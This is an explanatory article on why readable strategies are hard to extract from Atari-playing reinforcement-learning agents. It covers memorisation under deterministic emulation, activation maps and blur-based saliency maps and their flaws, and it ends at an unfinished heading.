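# Extracting a readable strategy from a reinforcement-learning agent that plays Atari games: the difficulty, and what attention and saliency methods show

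## What an Atari agent learns and what stating its strategy would require

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Since the early 2010s, researchers have used this method to train neural networks, called agents, to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, using only the screen image as input. Many of these agents beat people, but none of them provides an explanation of how it plays. Extracting a readable strategy means writing that explanation after training, as a short statement in words or simple rules of what the agent does, when, and on what basis.

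### The console and three of its games

Most of this work runs on the software introduced in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), which lets a program play games on an emulator of the Atari console. The program sends joystick positions and receives the screen, the change in score, and a signal when the game ends. The screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, in 128 colours, and refreshes 60 times a second. The joystick and its single button allow 18 actions. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory, so a game's underlying state is small. The software can also save the exact state of a game and restore it later, so a researcher can replay the same moment with one thing changed.

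In Pong, the agent controls the right paddle, the computer controls the left, and each side tries to get the ball past the other (Farama Foundation, *Pong*, current documentation). Each ball that gets past scores a point, and the first side to reach 21 wins (Atari, 1978, cartridge manual).

In Space Invaders, the agent moves a laser cannon and shoots at rows of aliens, earning more points for those in the back rows, according to the Farama Foundation's *SpaceInvaders* page. The game ends when enemy fire takes the agent's last life or the aliens reach the earth.

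In Breakout, the agent has five lives and uses a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks whose point values depend on their colour. The Farama Foundation's *Breakout* page describes the well-known trick of breaking through the wall and letting the ball destroy bricks from the far side by itself.

These games are deterministic, so the same button presses from the same start produce the same screens. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page warns that an agent can therefore score very well by memorising a sequence of presses and ignoring the screen. The usual countermeasure is "sticky actions", which give the emulator a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. The newest versions of the games have this switched on, but the variant the page describes as the most popular does not. Checking which version an agent trained on is therefore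 useful before accepting any account of how it tracks the ball.

### One rally of Pong

Suppose the opponent in Pong has just hit the ball toward the agent. The agent receives the screen, picks an action, and then receives the next screen. In a common setup, it chooses an action only on every fourth frame and repeats it in between, which makes 15 decisions a second. Each decision earns a reward of 0, even when the agent's paddle hits the ball. The agent receives +1 only when the ball gets past the opponent, and −1 if the agent misses it. The +1 therefore arrives well after the hit that won the point, and nothing the agent did in between affected that ball.

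Training deals with the delay by crediting each action with all the reward that follows it, while counting later rewards for less. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number just below 1, the agent learns to maximise the return

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) sets the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a point scored 20 decisions after a hit adds $0.99^{20}$, or about 0.82, to the return at the time of the hit. A single point is weak evidence about any one action. But over many games, good hits lead to points more often than bad ones do, and training gradually adjusts the network's weights to produce more good hits.

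In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues gave their network only the video, the reward, the end-of-game signal and the list of possible actions. Nothing in its input identified a ball or a paddle. Any concept of these objects that the network learned developed because it helped the score, and it may not match the human concept.

The reward can also rule out, or at least undercut, some plausible descriptions of an agent's strategy. During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 so that games with very different scoring could share the same settings. A back-row alien in Space Invaders then counts as much as a front-row one. If an agent trained this way seems to go for the more valuable aliens, their higher point values cannot be the reason. A high score also does not require playing in the ordinary sense. Bellemare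 and colleagues found that doing nothing in Tennis beat all their learning agents, because a player who refuses to play never loses a point.

### From the screen to an action

Training produces a policy, a function that maps what the agent has seen to a score or a probability for each action. In the agents of Greydanus and colleagues, for example, each frame is cropped and shrunk to 80 by 80 grey pixels, then passes through four convolutional layers (banks of small filters that respond to local patterns) and a memory layer of 256 units. For a game with $n$ actions, the network outputs $n+1$ numbers. Judging by the layer sizes, it has about 1.1 million adjustable weights.

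The first $n$ of these numbers are the logits, raw action scores that can take any value. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If $z_a$ is the logit of action $a$, the probability of that action is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

where the sum runs over all the actions. Say the choices are up, stay and down, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities come to about 67%, 24% and 9%, and the agent draws its move at random in those proportions. Only the gaps between logits matter here; 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities.

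The last number is the value estimate, the network's prediction of future reward if the agent carries on with its current policy from the present situation. In Pong, one would expect it to rise when the ball is about to pass the opponent and to fall when the agent's own paddle is too far away to reach the ball. The value estimate guides training but does not choose the action, so a trained agent would play exactly the same without it. Something on the screen can therefore strongly affect the value estimate without affecting the next move, and an explanation has to make clear whether it concerns the value estimate or the choice of action.

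### Kinds of agent, and what they get to see

Three families of agent come up often. A deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2013, predicts the return for each possible action and takes the action with the highest prediction. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, which learns a policy and a value estimate together from many copies of the game running in parallel. A2C is the version in which the copies update the network at the same time. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which also learns a policy and usually a value estimate, but makes several training passes over each batch of play and removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, in one update.

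For someone trying to read off a strategy, A3C and PPO differ mostly in how their weights were trained. Their difference from DQN matters more, because a DQN outputs a forecast of reward for each action. It takes the action with the highest forecast, even if the margin is small, so a small change to the screen can change the action while barely changing the forecasts.

Even the early agents played some of these games well. The 2013 DQN averaged 20 points in Pong, where a perfect score is 21 and a human expert scored −3. It averaged 168 in Breakout against the expert's 31, but only 581 in Space Invaders against the expert's 3,690. Five years later, Greydanus and colleagues trained agents that scored well above human baselines in all three games.

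A single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Mnih and colleagues handled this by stacking the last four frames the agent had received into one input of 84 by 84 by 4 numbers. The alternative is to feed in one frame at a time and give the network a memory, usually an LSTM, a layer that carries information forward from step to step. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) tested such a memory on *Flickering Pong*, a version of the game in which each screen has a 50% chance of being blank. The agent has to piece together the ball's path from the frames it does see. Individual memory units came to respond to events that no single frame could reveal, such as the ball bouncing off a paddle or the agent missing it.

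The cause of an action may no longer be on the screen, which complicates any explanation that starts from the current picture. The agent may also miss things that a person watching the game would see. When Mnih and colleagues had their agent look at every fourth frame of Space Invaders, it could not see the lasers, because they blink in time with the skipping. Switching to every third frame made them visible. If the researchers had not noticed the problem, an observer could easily have concluded that the agent was dodging shots that never appeared in its input.

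### Two meanings of "attention"

Papers on Atari agents use "attention" in two senses. In the strict sense, an attention mechanism is a part of the network that weights regions of its input before passing them on. The agent uses these weights in computing its action, and they can be read directly while it runs.

In the loose sense, an agent "attends to" something if its output changes when that thing changes. Greydanus and colleagues use the word this way throughout, although their network has no attention mechanism. They use saliency maps, which are pictures computed after training that show how strongly each part of the screen affects the output.

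Attention weights and sensitivity need not agree. A network can put a large weight on a region and then discard most of that information in a later layer, or put a small weight on the ball and still depend on it heavily. Reserving "attention" for the mechanism and calling the rest "sensitivity" would save some confusion, but the literature uses "attention" for both, so a reader has to check each time whether the network has an attention mechanism. Neither meaning has much to do with a person looking at something, since an ordinary convolutional agent receives every pixel of the preprocessed frame at every step.

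### What a stated strategy should do

Researchers who study explanations already have a name for most of what is needed here. Simulatability, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it, is the degree to which someone who has the explanation can correctly predict the model's outputs. The paper also passes on a distinction that Hase and Bansal drew in 2020. Forward simulation means predicting the output for a given input, and counterfactual simulation means predicting it after somebody has altered the input. With a limit on length added, this gives a usable yardstick. A stated strategy should:

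1. predict the agent's action in new frames, which its author did not use in writing it;
2. say how the action would change if the game changed;
3. be short enough for a person to follow.

"It looks at the ball" is a typical description of a Pong agent, but it fully meets only the third requirement. It fails the first because it doesn't let a reader predict whether the agent will move up, move down or stay in a new frame with the ball near the top of the screen and the paddle in the middle. The description would be just as true of an agent that avoids the ball. It partly meets the second requirement because it implies that erasing the ball should make some difference, but it doesn't specify what difference.

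"It moves up when the ball is above its paddle" is barely longer, but it makes specific predictions. The agent should move up in the new frame, the upward push should disappear if the ball is shifted below the paddle, and repainting the opponent's paddle should change nothing. The sentence may well be false, because the agent may instead head for the place where the ball will arrive. An easy test is to collect frames where the ball is above the paddle but dropping steeply enough to end up below it. The simple rule predicts that the agent will move up in these frames and the interception rule predicts that it will move down, so the agent's choices show which rule is right.

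Scoring the first requirement takes some care. If an agent draws its moves with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, predictions from even a perfect description of its policy will match the actual move only 67% of the time, so the description should be compared with the probabilities or the most likely action. The score also needs a baseline, because if an agent keeps still in most frames, "it never moves" will be right in most frames. Pong offers six actions, including both RIGHT and RIGHTFIRE, and a description that gets the paddle's direction right should not lose marks for the wrong button code.

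A subtler problem is that a person or program may be able to predict the agent's actions without the explanation. Some recent studies replace human readers with language models, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that these can bypass the explanation. People who have played Pong may also predict well without it. The test should therefore measure how much the explanation improves the reader's predictions.

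The second requirement is needed because a stated strategy can predict the agent's moves well in the ordinary game and still be wrong about the reasons for them. When two things on the screen always move together, a rule about either one predicts equally well, and only a change that separates them can show which one the agent uses. In the extreme case, an agent has memorised its button presses. Its moves may fit a sensible rule about the ball for the whole game, yet continue unchanged after someone removes the ball. Counterfactual explanations identify what change in the input would change the output. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers, describes them as under-represented in the field. The survey also separates explanations of a whole policy from explanations of a stretch of play or a single action. A strategy here means a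 claim about the whole policy, so a convincing account of one frame is at most evidence for it.

Without the third requirement, the other two would be trivial, because a copy of the network meets both perfectly. It is harder to say how "short enough" should be measured. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) measures it without human judges. It trains simpler policies to imitate neural networks, translates them into a common language so that different kinds can be compared, and computes two proxies for simulatability. Any such measure depends on the vocabulary it allows. "The ball is above the paddle" takes only six words because the reader can already find the ball and the paddle. Written in terms of pixel values, the same rule would be long and almost unreadable.

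## Why the strategy is hard to read from the network or from play

The obvious places to look for an agent's strategy are its network and recordings of its games. The network contains everything that determines the agent's actions, but in a form nobody can read directly. The recordings are easy to follow, but they are usually consistent with more than one strategy.

### 1.7 million unlabelled numbers

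The network is simple to build. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines the standard DQN in about 20 lines of code. This is the version from 2015, which many later papers reuse. Its input is four grey frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 brightness values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists the size of each layer, and the number of weights follows from those sizes:

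| Layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 32 filters, 8 × 8 pixels, over 4 frames | 8 × 8 × 4 × 32 + 32 | 8,224 |
| 64 filters, 4 × 4 | 4 × 4 × 32 × 64 + 64 | 32,832 |
| 64 filters, 3 × 3 | 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 + 64 | 36,928 |
| 512 units, each connected to a 7 × 7 grid of 64 filter outputs | 3,136 × 512 + 512 | 1,606,144 |
| 18 outputs, one per action | 512 × 18 + 18 | 9,234 |
| Total | | 1,693,362 |

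The last term in each calculation is the number of constants, one per filter or unit. The smaller 2013 network of Mnih and colleagues has about 680,000 weights, counted the same way.

About 95% of the weights are in the fourth layer, where each of the 512 units computes a weighted sum of 3,136 numbers. No weight or unit is labeled "ball". If the network represents the ball's position at all, it may do so through a pattern across many units, which researchers have to find by experiment.

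*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a large collection of trained agents and tools for looking inside them. The first layer is the easiest to interpret because its weights apply directly to pixels. Some of its filters resemble edge detectors, though less crisply than in networks trained on photographs. In a deeper layer of a Seaquest agent, the researchers found a unit that responded to submarines. They noticed it while watching videos of the network's activity during play, then checked it by collecting the patches of screen that activated it most. These methods identified what the unit responds to, but not what the agent does when the unit is active.

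Shrinking the network does not make its strategy much easier to read. In *Policy Distillation* (2015), Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues trained small networks to imitate DQNs on ten games. Networks with 113,346 weights, a fifteenth of the original number, performed as well as the DQNs on average. Even a network with 61,954 weights scored 15.7 in Pong against the DQN's 16.2, although in Space Invaders it scored only about a fifth as much as the DQN. But 62,000 unlabelled weights are hardly more readable than 1.7 million, because the missing labels are a bigger obstacle than the number of weights.

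### Play that fits several rules

Suppose a Space Invaders agent starts at the left edge and clears the aliens column by column, moving right. "Shoot at the nearest column" and "shoot at the leftmost column" then predict the same action in every frame. The rules predict different actions only if something puts the cannon to the right of the remaining aliens, which never happens in this agent's own play. At 15 decisions a second, ten hours of recordings would contain 540,000 decisions and might not include one that distinguishes the two rules. In Pong, it can be similarly unclear whether an agent follows the ball or the opponent's paddle, and some agents do turn out to follow the paddle.

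Watching more closely does not make an agent's strategy readable. Greydanus and colleagues put hints on the screen that showed the right move, and they could not tell by eye which of their agents were using them.

In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) demonstrated the problem in a task small enough to check completely. A simulated taxi must deliver five passengers before it runs out of fuel. The agent receives ten labelled numbers, such as the taxi's position and remaining fuel. The researchers trained 100 networks on the same examples of perfect driving, changing only the random starting weights. They then compared the networks using a model checker, a program that works through every situation an agent can reach. Of these networks, 82 behaved identically and always delivered all five passengers.

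These 82 networks differed internally. The researchers ranked the ten inputs by how strongly small changes in each affected a network's output. Some networks ranked fuel above the taxi's horizontal position, while others reversed that order. The rankings are somewhat suspect because all the published ones put a flag called "done" first, and that flag presumably changes only when the task is over. The networks' behaviour is stronger evidence that they differed. When Gross and colleagues lengthened the task to seven jobs, five of the networks that had behaved identically before had 0%, 100%, 0%, 17.6% and 94% chances of finishing.

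Nobody could have predicted this spread from recordings of the original task, because the networks all behaved the same way on it. An account of one network's behaviour on five jobs would have fitted every network, but it would not have shown how any of them would respond to a change in the game. Atari is harder still, because an agent might reach too many screens for anyone to list and check.

### Plans longer than one frame

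In Breakout, an agent that is digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall still has to return every ball, so the ball's position adequately explains each movement of the paddle. Someone could explain a hundred such frames correctly without mentioning the tunnel, which is the interesting part of the strategy.

The value estimate accounts for future rewards, but it combines them into one number. With a discount factor of 0.99, an estimate of 0.5 could mean an even chance of scoring a point immediately or a certain point 69 decisions later, since $0.99^{69} \approx 0.5$. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) makes this objection and proposes predicting the outcome separately for each future step, up to a chosen limit. These predictions would distinguish the two cases but would not show what the agent plans to do in the meantime.

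Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested how much people learn from explanations of different lengths. They trained four Ms. Pacman agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. One hundred participants then tried to work out an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour. Guessing at random among the four goals would be right 25% of the time.

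Participants were most accurate, at 53.0%, with a video of what the agent had done after a similar moment in training. Accuracy was 34.9% with a forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps, largely because the forecast was negative only for the agent trained to lose a life. The two explanations of the next action did about as well as guessing, with 28.7% for a written description and 22.5% for a saliency map. With the saliency map, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals.

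This is fairly good evidence that explaining one decision does not convey a longer plan. It is weaker evidence that videos solve the problem, because the researchers chose goals that would produce visibly different behaviour, and picking one of four goals is much easier than stating a policy. Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. With the written descriptions of the next action, more confident answers were less accurate.

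### Winning by memory

There may also be no general strategy to find, since an agent in a deterministic game can win with memorised button presses.

In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) measured how well a program can play by replaying memorized actions, using an algorithm they call the Brute. It stores the sequences of actions and screens it has encountered and replays the one that has earned the most, with occasional random changes that might score higher. It has no concept of an alien or a laser. In an earlier comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

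Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions to defeat this kind of memorisation. If the agent chooses action $a$ at time $t$, the emulator executes

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

where $A_{t-1}$ is the action it executed on the previous frame and $\varsigma$ is usually 0.25. For an agent that acts every four frames, a new action has a 25% chance of starting at least one frame late, but only about a 0.4% chance of missing all four frames. A player who is watching the ball can correct for such small delays. A memorised sequence cannot, and the errors accumulate.

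The researchers trained the Brute and a DQN for 50 million frames on five games, with and without sticky actions, and averaged the scores over the last 100 games:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
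| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In Space Invaders, the Brute scored more than twice as much as the DQN until sticky actions cut its score by 90%. The DQN's score barely changed. Because the researchers trained a fresh DQN for each condition, the table shows that a DQN can learn to play well with sticky actions, but not whether one trained without them would still play well if they were switched on. The result therefore doesn't rule out that DQNs memorise.

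Some older safeguards are weak because they vary only the start of the game. A common one has the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, and another starts from positions that human players reached. Machado and colleagues point out that the game is still deterministic after that, and that methods like the Brute still perform well.

The same doubt applies to neural networks trained in deterministic games. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) developed a way to turn an agent with memory into a finite-state machine. This is a diagram in which the agent moves between a limited number of memory states, each with a fixed action. They forced the network's memory and its processed view of the screen through narrow layers whose units take only the values −1, 0 and 1. Then they ran the agent and recorded which combinations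 occurred and what followed each one.

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) applied this to seven deterministic Atari games and looked for decision points, the states where the agent's next step depended on the screen. One Space Invaders machine had 102 of them. The researchers then kept only one branch at each decision point, which left a fixed sequence of actions that ignored the screen. Scores did not drop in any of the seven games. The pruned agents still scored 21 in Pong, 404 in Breakout and 1,820 in Space Invaders.

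If a game is fully deterministic and the agent always picks its top action, anyone can record one game and replay the button presses for the same score. A winning sequence therefore doesn't prove that the original network ignored the screen, but it does prove that a perfect score in such a game is no evidence that the agent learned a rule about the ball. Danesh and colleagues note that the earlier analysis found a Pong policy that scores 21 points using only the current screen, with no memory. Their own pruned policy gets the same score using only its place in the sequence.

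Anyone describing an agent's strategy should therefore first run the agent with sticky actions. If the score collapses, the agent may have only memorized a list of button presses. Testing is safer than relying on the version number because the emulator has not always behaved as intended. *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* (2021) quotes Bellemare, who helped create the emulator, saying that its determinism "has always been brittle at best".

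### Concepts that do not match ours

Even an agent that responds to the screen may rely on features that have no simple names. Several of the partly trained Ms. Pacman agents that Greydanus and colleagues examined seemed to track neither Pacman nor the ghosts, which people would use to describe the game. They appeared to infer Pacman's position from the corridors, which change appearance as Pacman eats the dots. The description "It goes left when it is near the right-hand wall" might predict such an agent's moves for a while, but it would be wrong about the cue the agent uses.

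Visual similarity can be a poor guide to how the network distinguishes frames. Rusu and colleagues show two Pong frames that differ by only a few pixels but receive different action values, and two very different Space Invaders frames that receive almost the same ones. The Pong case makes sense, since a few pixels can determine whether the paddle reaches the ball, but a person sorting frames by appearance would still group both pairs wrongly.

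A policy can be reduced to a small finite-state machine and still be hard to read. Koul and colleagues reduced a perfect Pong policy to three memory states and ten observation symbols. But each symbol stands for a whole set of screens, and they did not establish what the screens in a set have in common. When Danesh and colleagues looked at the frames behind single states in such minimal machines, the frames seemed unrelated to a human eye. The minimisation algorithm merges any states that lead to equivalent behaviour, whether or not a person would see a connection.

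Danesh and colleagues therefore went back to the machines before minimisation, which have more than 380 states for Pong and at least 1,700 for Space Invaders. They could simplify the diagrams by collapsing long stretches without decisions into single arrows, but the parts of the screen that drove the remaining decisions often made little strategic sense. A faithful description can thus be short but meaningless to a reader, or detailed but too long to use, and there is no guarantee that a short and meaningful one exists.

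### Mapping a DQN's activations

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) made an early attempt to get around these obstacles by looking for what the game states that a network groups together have in common. They recorded 120,000 states from DQNs playing Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. For each state, they saved the activations of the 512 units in the last hidden layer, just before the network scores the actions. The network treats states with similar activations alike, even if they look different on screen.

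To make this visible, the researchers first compressed the 512 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They then used t-SNE to plot each moment of play as a point on a flat map, so that close neighbours in the data stayed close together. They coloured the points by hand-coded features, such as the ball's direction or the number of missing bricks, and clicked on points to see the original frames. They also traced how the agent moved from one cluster to another during a game.

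In Breakout, the map showed a plan with two stages. In three clusters, which differed in the ball's position and direction, the agent was digging a tunnel on the left side of the wall. Once it entered these clusters, the agent stayed in them until the tunnel was finished. It then moved to another group of clusters, where it tried to keep the ball above the bricks. One of those clusters came from an emulator bug that lets the ball slip through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states the same high value as states with a finished tunnel, so it was grouping states by what would happen next as well as by appearance.

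The map of Seaquest was more useful for finding weaknesses. The agent controls a submarine that shoots enemies, rescues divers and must surface for oxygen. The clusters separated states by oxygen level and by whether the agent had picked up a diver. Yet a diver waiting nearby did not raise the value estimate, and the agent sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies. It never carried more than two divers, although the large bonus requires six. This helps explain why it scored about 5,000 points, compared with a human expert's 100,000.

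In Pacman, the agent collected the four bonus items at very specific times and in a fixed order, starting at the bottom left. Zahavy and colleagues describe this as a policy based on location. A memorised route would look much the same, so we cannot tell from the map alone which of the two the agent learned.

Reading the maps took a lot of manual work, which Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor describe in *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016) as tedious and dependent on an experienced eye. So the researchers also automated the grouping with what Zahavy and colleagues call a semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP). It reduces thousands of moments of play to a diagram of roughly 15 to 25 situations, with arrows for the agent's usual transitions between them.

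The algorithm starts from each state's two map coordinates and its value estimate. It assigns a state to a group only if the states just before and after it also lie close to that group, so each group covers a continuous stretch of play. Each arrow represents a "skill", meaning whatever the agent does to get from one group to the next. The algorithm counts transitions in the recordings to estimate how long each skill takes and how often the agent uses it.

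Different settings produce different diagrams, so Zahavy and colleagues chose among them with four measures. One compares the diagram's predicted rewards with the network's own value estimates. Two others favour compact groups and few jumps between groups. The fourth is the entropy

$$e = -\sum_i |C_i| \sum_j P_{ij} \log P_{ij}$$

where $|C_i|$ is the number of states in group $i$ and $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the agent goes from there to group $j$. The entropy is low when the agent nearly always leaves a group for the same next one. None of 10,000 random groupings beat the chosen diagram.

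For Breakout, the automatic diagram recovered most of the two-stage plan. In an earlier version, Ben Zrihem and colleagues found some groups easy to interpret, including one for digging the left tunnel. Other groups had arrows in many directions, and averaging their frames gave a confusing picture.

Zahavy and colleagues also used the diagrams to detect games that were going badly. They built one diagram from the best games and another from the worst, then stopped a new game once its transitions looked more like those in the second. The games they let continue had average scores 36% above the overall average in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. The agent played no better, since the gain came from leaving out games that were likely to end poorly.

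Of the obstacles above, this approach deals best with time. It revealed the tunnel plan, which no explanation of a single frame would show. But it describes only how the agent moves between situations. The researchers say that their model does not define the policy within each skill, so a reader who knows that the agent is "digging the left tunnel" still cannot predict whether the paddle will move left or right in the next frame. People also had to supply the names, and they could only colour the map by features they had thought to program.

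Zahavy and colleagues also did not change the game to check their interpretations. For example, they suspected that the Breakout agent relied on the digits of the score display. The game has two identical walls worth 448 points each, and the best agents of the time stalled at around 450, possibly because the new score made the second wall unfamiliar. Maps of which pixels affected the value estimate supported this suspicion. The researchers suggested training an agent that cannot see the score, but did not report doing so.

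Greydanus and colleagues later objected that the diagrams are external to the network and show little about what it perceives, and that people without training in machine learning find clusters and transition statistics hard to understand. They instead measured which parts of the screen each individual decision depended on.

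## Finding what matters by blurring parts of the screen

Suppose we blur the ball in a single frame of Pong and run the agent's network on the result. If the output changes a lot, the decision at that moment depended on the ball. If blurring a corner of the background changes nothing, that corner probably did not matter. Greydanus and colleagues used this idea to make a saliency map for every frame of a game. The method is still in use. For example, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same kind of blur but measures the change in an inner layer of the network instead of its output.

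Earlier saliency maps for Atari agents mostly used gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. Gradients are quick to compute and have an exact definition, but the maps were hard to read. Greydanus and colleagues suspect this is because gradients can highlight changes that make no sense as a picture, such as brightening scattered, unrelated pixels. Blurring a patch of the screen, by contrast, leaves it looking roughly like part of the game.

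### From one blurred patch to a map

For each frame, the procedure is:

1. Run the network as usual and record the logits and the value estimate.
2. Make a blurred copy of the frame and blend a small, soft-edged patch of it into the original.
3. Run the network on the altered frame, leaving its memory of earlier frames alone.
4. Score the patch as half the squared change in the logits. Do the same for the value estimate.
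5. Move the patch 5 pixels and repeat until it has covered the whole frame.
6. Enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the screen and lay it over the picture, usually in blue for the policy and red for the value estimate.

The network's input is 80 by 80 pixels, so steps of 5 pixels give 16 × 16 = 256 patches. Including one run on the unaltered frame, each frame takes 257 runs, and a recording of 2,000 frames takes about half a million.

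The altered frame in step 2, for a patch centred on pixel $(i,j)$, is

$$I'_t(p) = I_t(p) + m(p)\,\bigl(B_t(p) - I_t(p)\bigr)$$

Here $p$ is any pixel, $I_t(p)$ is its brightness in the frame at time $t$, and $B_t(p)$ is its brightness in a copy of the frame blurred with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The mask $m$ sets how far each pixel moves towards its blurred value, from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (fully blurred). The mask is a bell-shaped bump with a standard deviation of 5 pixels (a variance of 25), so ten pixels from the centre it has fallen to about 14% of its peak.

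The policy score is

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \right\rVert^2$$

where $\pi_u$ gives the logits, $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only the last frame altered. The double bars mean squaring the change in each logit and adding up the squares. The value estimate is a single number, so its score is simpler:

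$$S_V(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left( V(I_{1:t}) - V(I'_{1:t}) \right)^2$$

Greydanus and colleagues blurred patches of the screen rather than covering them with grey squares, because a grey square adds information as well as removing it. They give the example of an image classifier whose confidence score for "elephant" rises because something grey was added to the image. In Pong, a solid rectangle might resemble a paddle. Blurring the ball spreads out its pixels, which makes its position uncertain without adding a new object to the screen.

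They used logits instead of probabilities because the maps came out sharper, probably because softmax shrinks differences when the agent is nearly certain. If one action already has a probability of 99.9%, a blur can change the logits substantially while barely changing the probabilities.

### A worked example

Take a Pong agent with three choices (stay, up and down) and logits of 0.2, 1.5 and −0.4. These give probabilities of about 19%, 70% and 11%, so the agent will probably move up. With the ball blurred, the logits become 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the score is

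$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.1^2 + (-1.1)^2 + 0.9^2\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.01 + 1.21 + 0.81) = 1.015$$

The probabilities are now about 30%, 33% and 37%. Without a clear view of the ball, the agent has almost no preference.

Blurring a patch of background changes the logits only slightly, to 0.2, 1.4 and −0.4, which gives a score of ½ × 0.1² = 0.005. The ball scores about 200 times as much as the background, so it would appear bright on the map and the background would appear dark.

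Squaring removes the signs, so the score does not show which way the decision moved. A patch that pushes the agent up and a patch that keeps it from moving up can look identical. The map for this frame would support the claim that the ball matters now, but not that the agent moves up when the ball is above its paddle.

### Where the score misleads

Now suppose blurring some other patch adds 1 to all three logits, giving 1.2, 2.5 and 0.6. The score is ½ × (1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5, which is higher than the score for the ball. But softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so the probabilities don't change. The map would be brightest at a patch that has no influence on the agent's move.

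A little algebra isolates the problem. If $\Delta_a$ is the change in the logit of action $a$, and $\bar\Delta$ is the average change over all $n$ actions, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \Delta_a^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,n\,\bar\Delta^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a (\Delta_a - \bar\Delta)^2$$

The first term on the right shifts all actions equally, so it cannot affect the policy. It accounts for all of the 1.5 in the last example, but for less than 0.002 of the ball's 1.015. Subtracting the average change before scoring would remove it.

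That would still leave the score sensitive to actions the agent almost never takes. If the logit for "down" rose from −6 to −3 while the other two logits stayed at 0.2 and 1.5, the score would be 4.5, although the probability of moving down would rise only from 0.04% to 0.9%.

Later work suggests that these problems matter in practice. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) criticised the score for adding up changes over all actions. They found that chess players solved 40.84% of puzzles with maps scored this way, against 56.67% with no map. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) found that the maps depended little on the weights of a DQN's output layer, which scores the actions, and that counting changes only for the chosen action largely fixed this.

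Blurring also misses some things that matter to the agent. If the screen around a patch is one flat colour, blurring doesn't change it, so the score is exactly 0 even if the agent is moving there because the space is empty. Blurring also changes small objects more than large ones. An object one pixel wide and two high keeps only about 4% of its contrast, while the middle of a block 20 pixels across keeps more than 99%. The method therefore works well for finding a small ball but poorly for finding the inside of a large object. Because of these limits, a dark area on the map is weaker evidence that the agent ignores that part of the screen than a bright area is that the agent uses it.

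The patch is also fairly wide, about 12 pixels across at half its peak strength, or 15% of the frame's width. When the ball is about to touch the paddle, one patch blurs both. The maps look smooth because the patch is wide and because they are enlarged from a coarse grid. Gradient maps look more speckled because they have a separate value for every pixel, so the cleaner look of the blur maps is not evidence that they are more accurate.

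Readers also can't compare the strength of the two colours, because the Breakout code published by Greydanus and colleagues multiplies the policy scores by 200 and the value scores by 100 before drawing them. A region may look more blue than red only because the policy scores, shown in blue, have the larger multiplier.

### The kill shot in Pong

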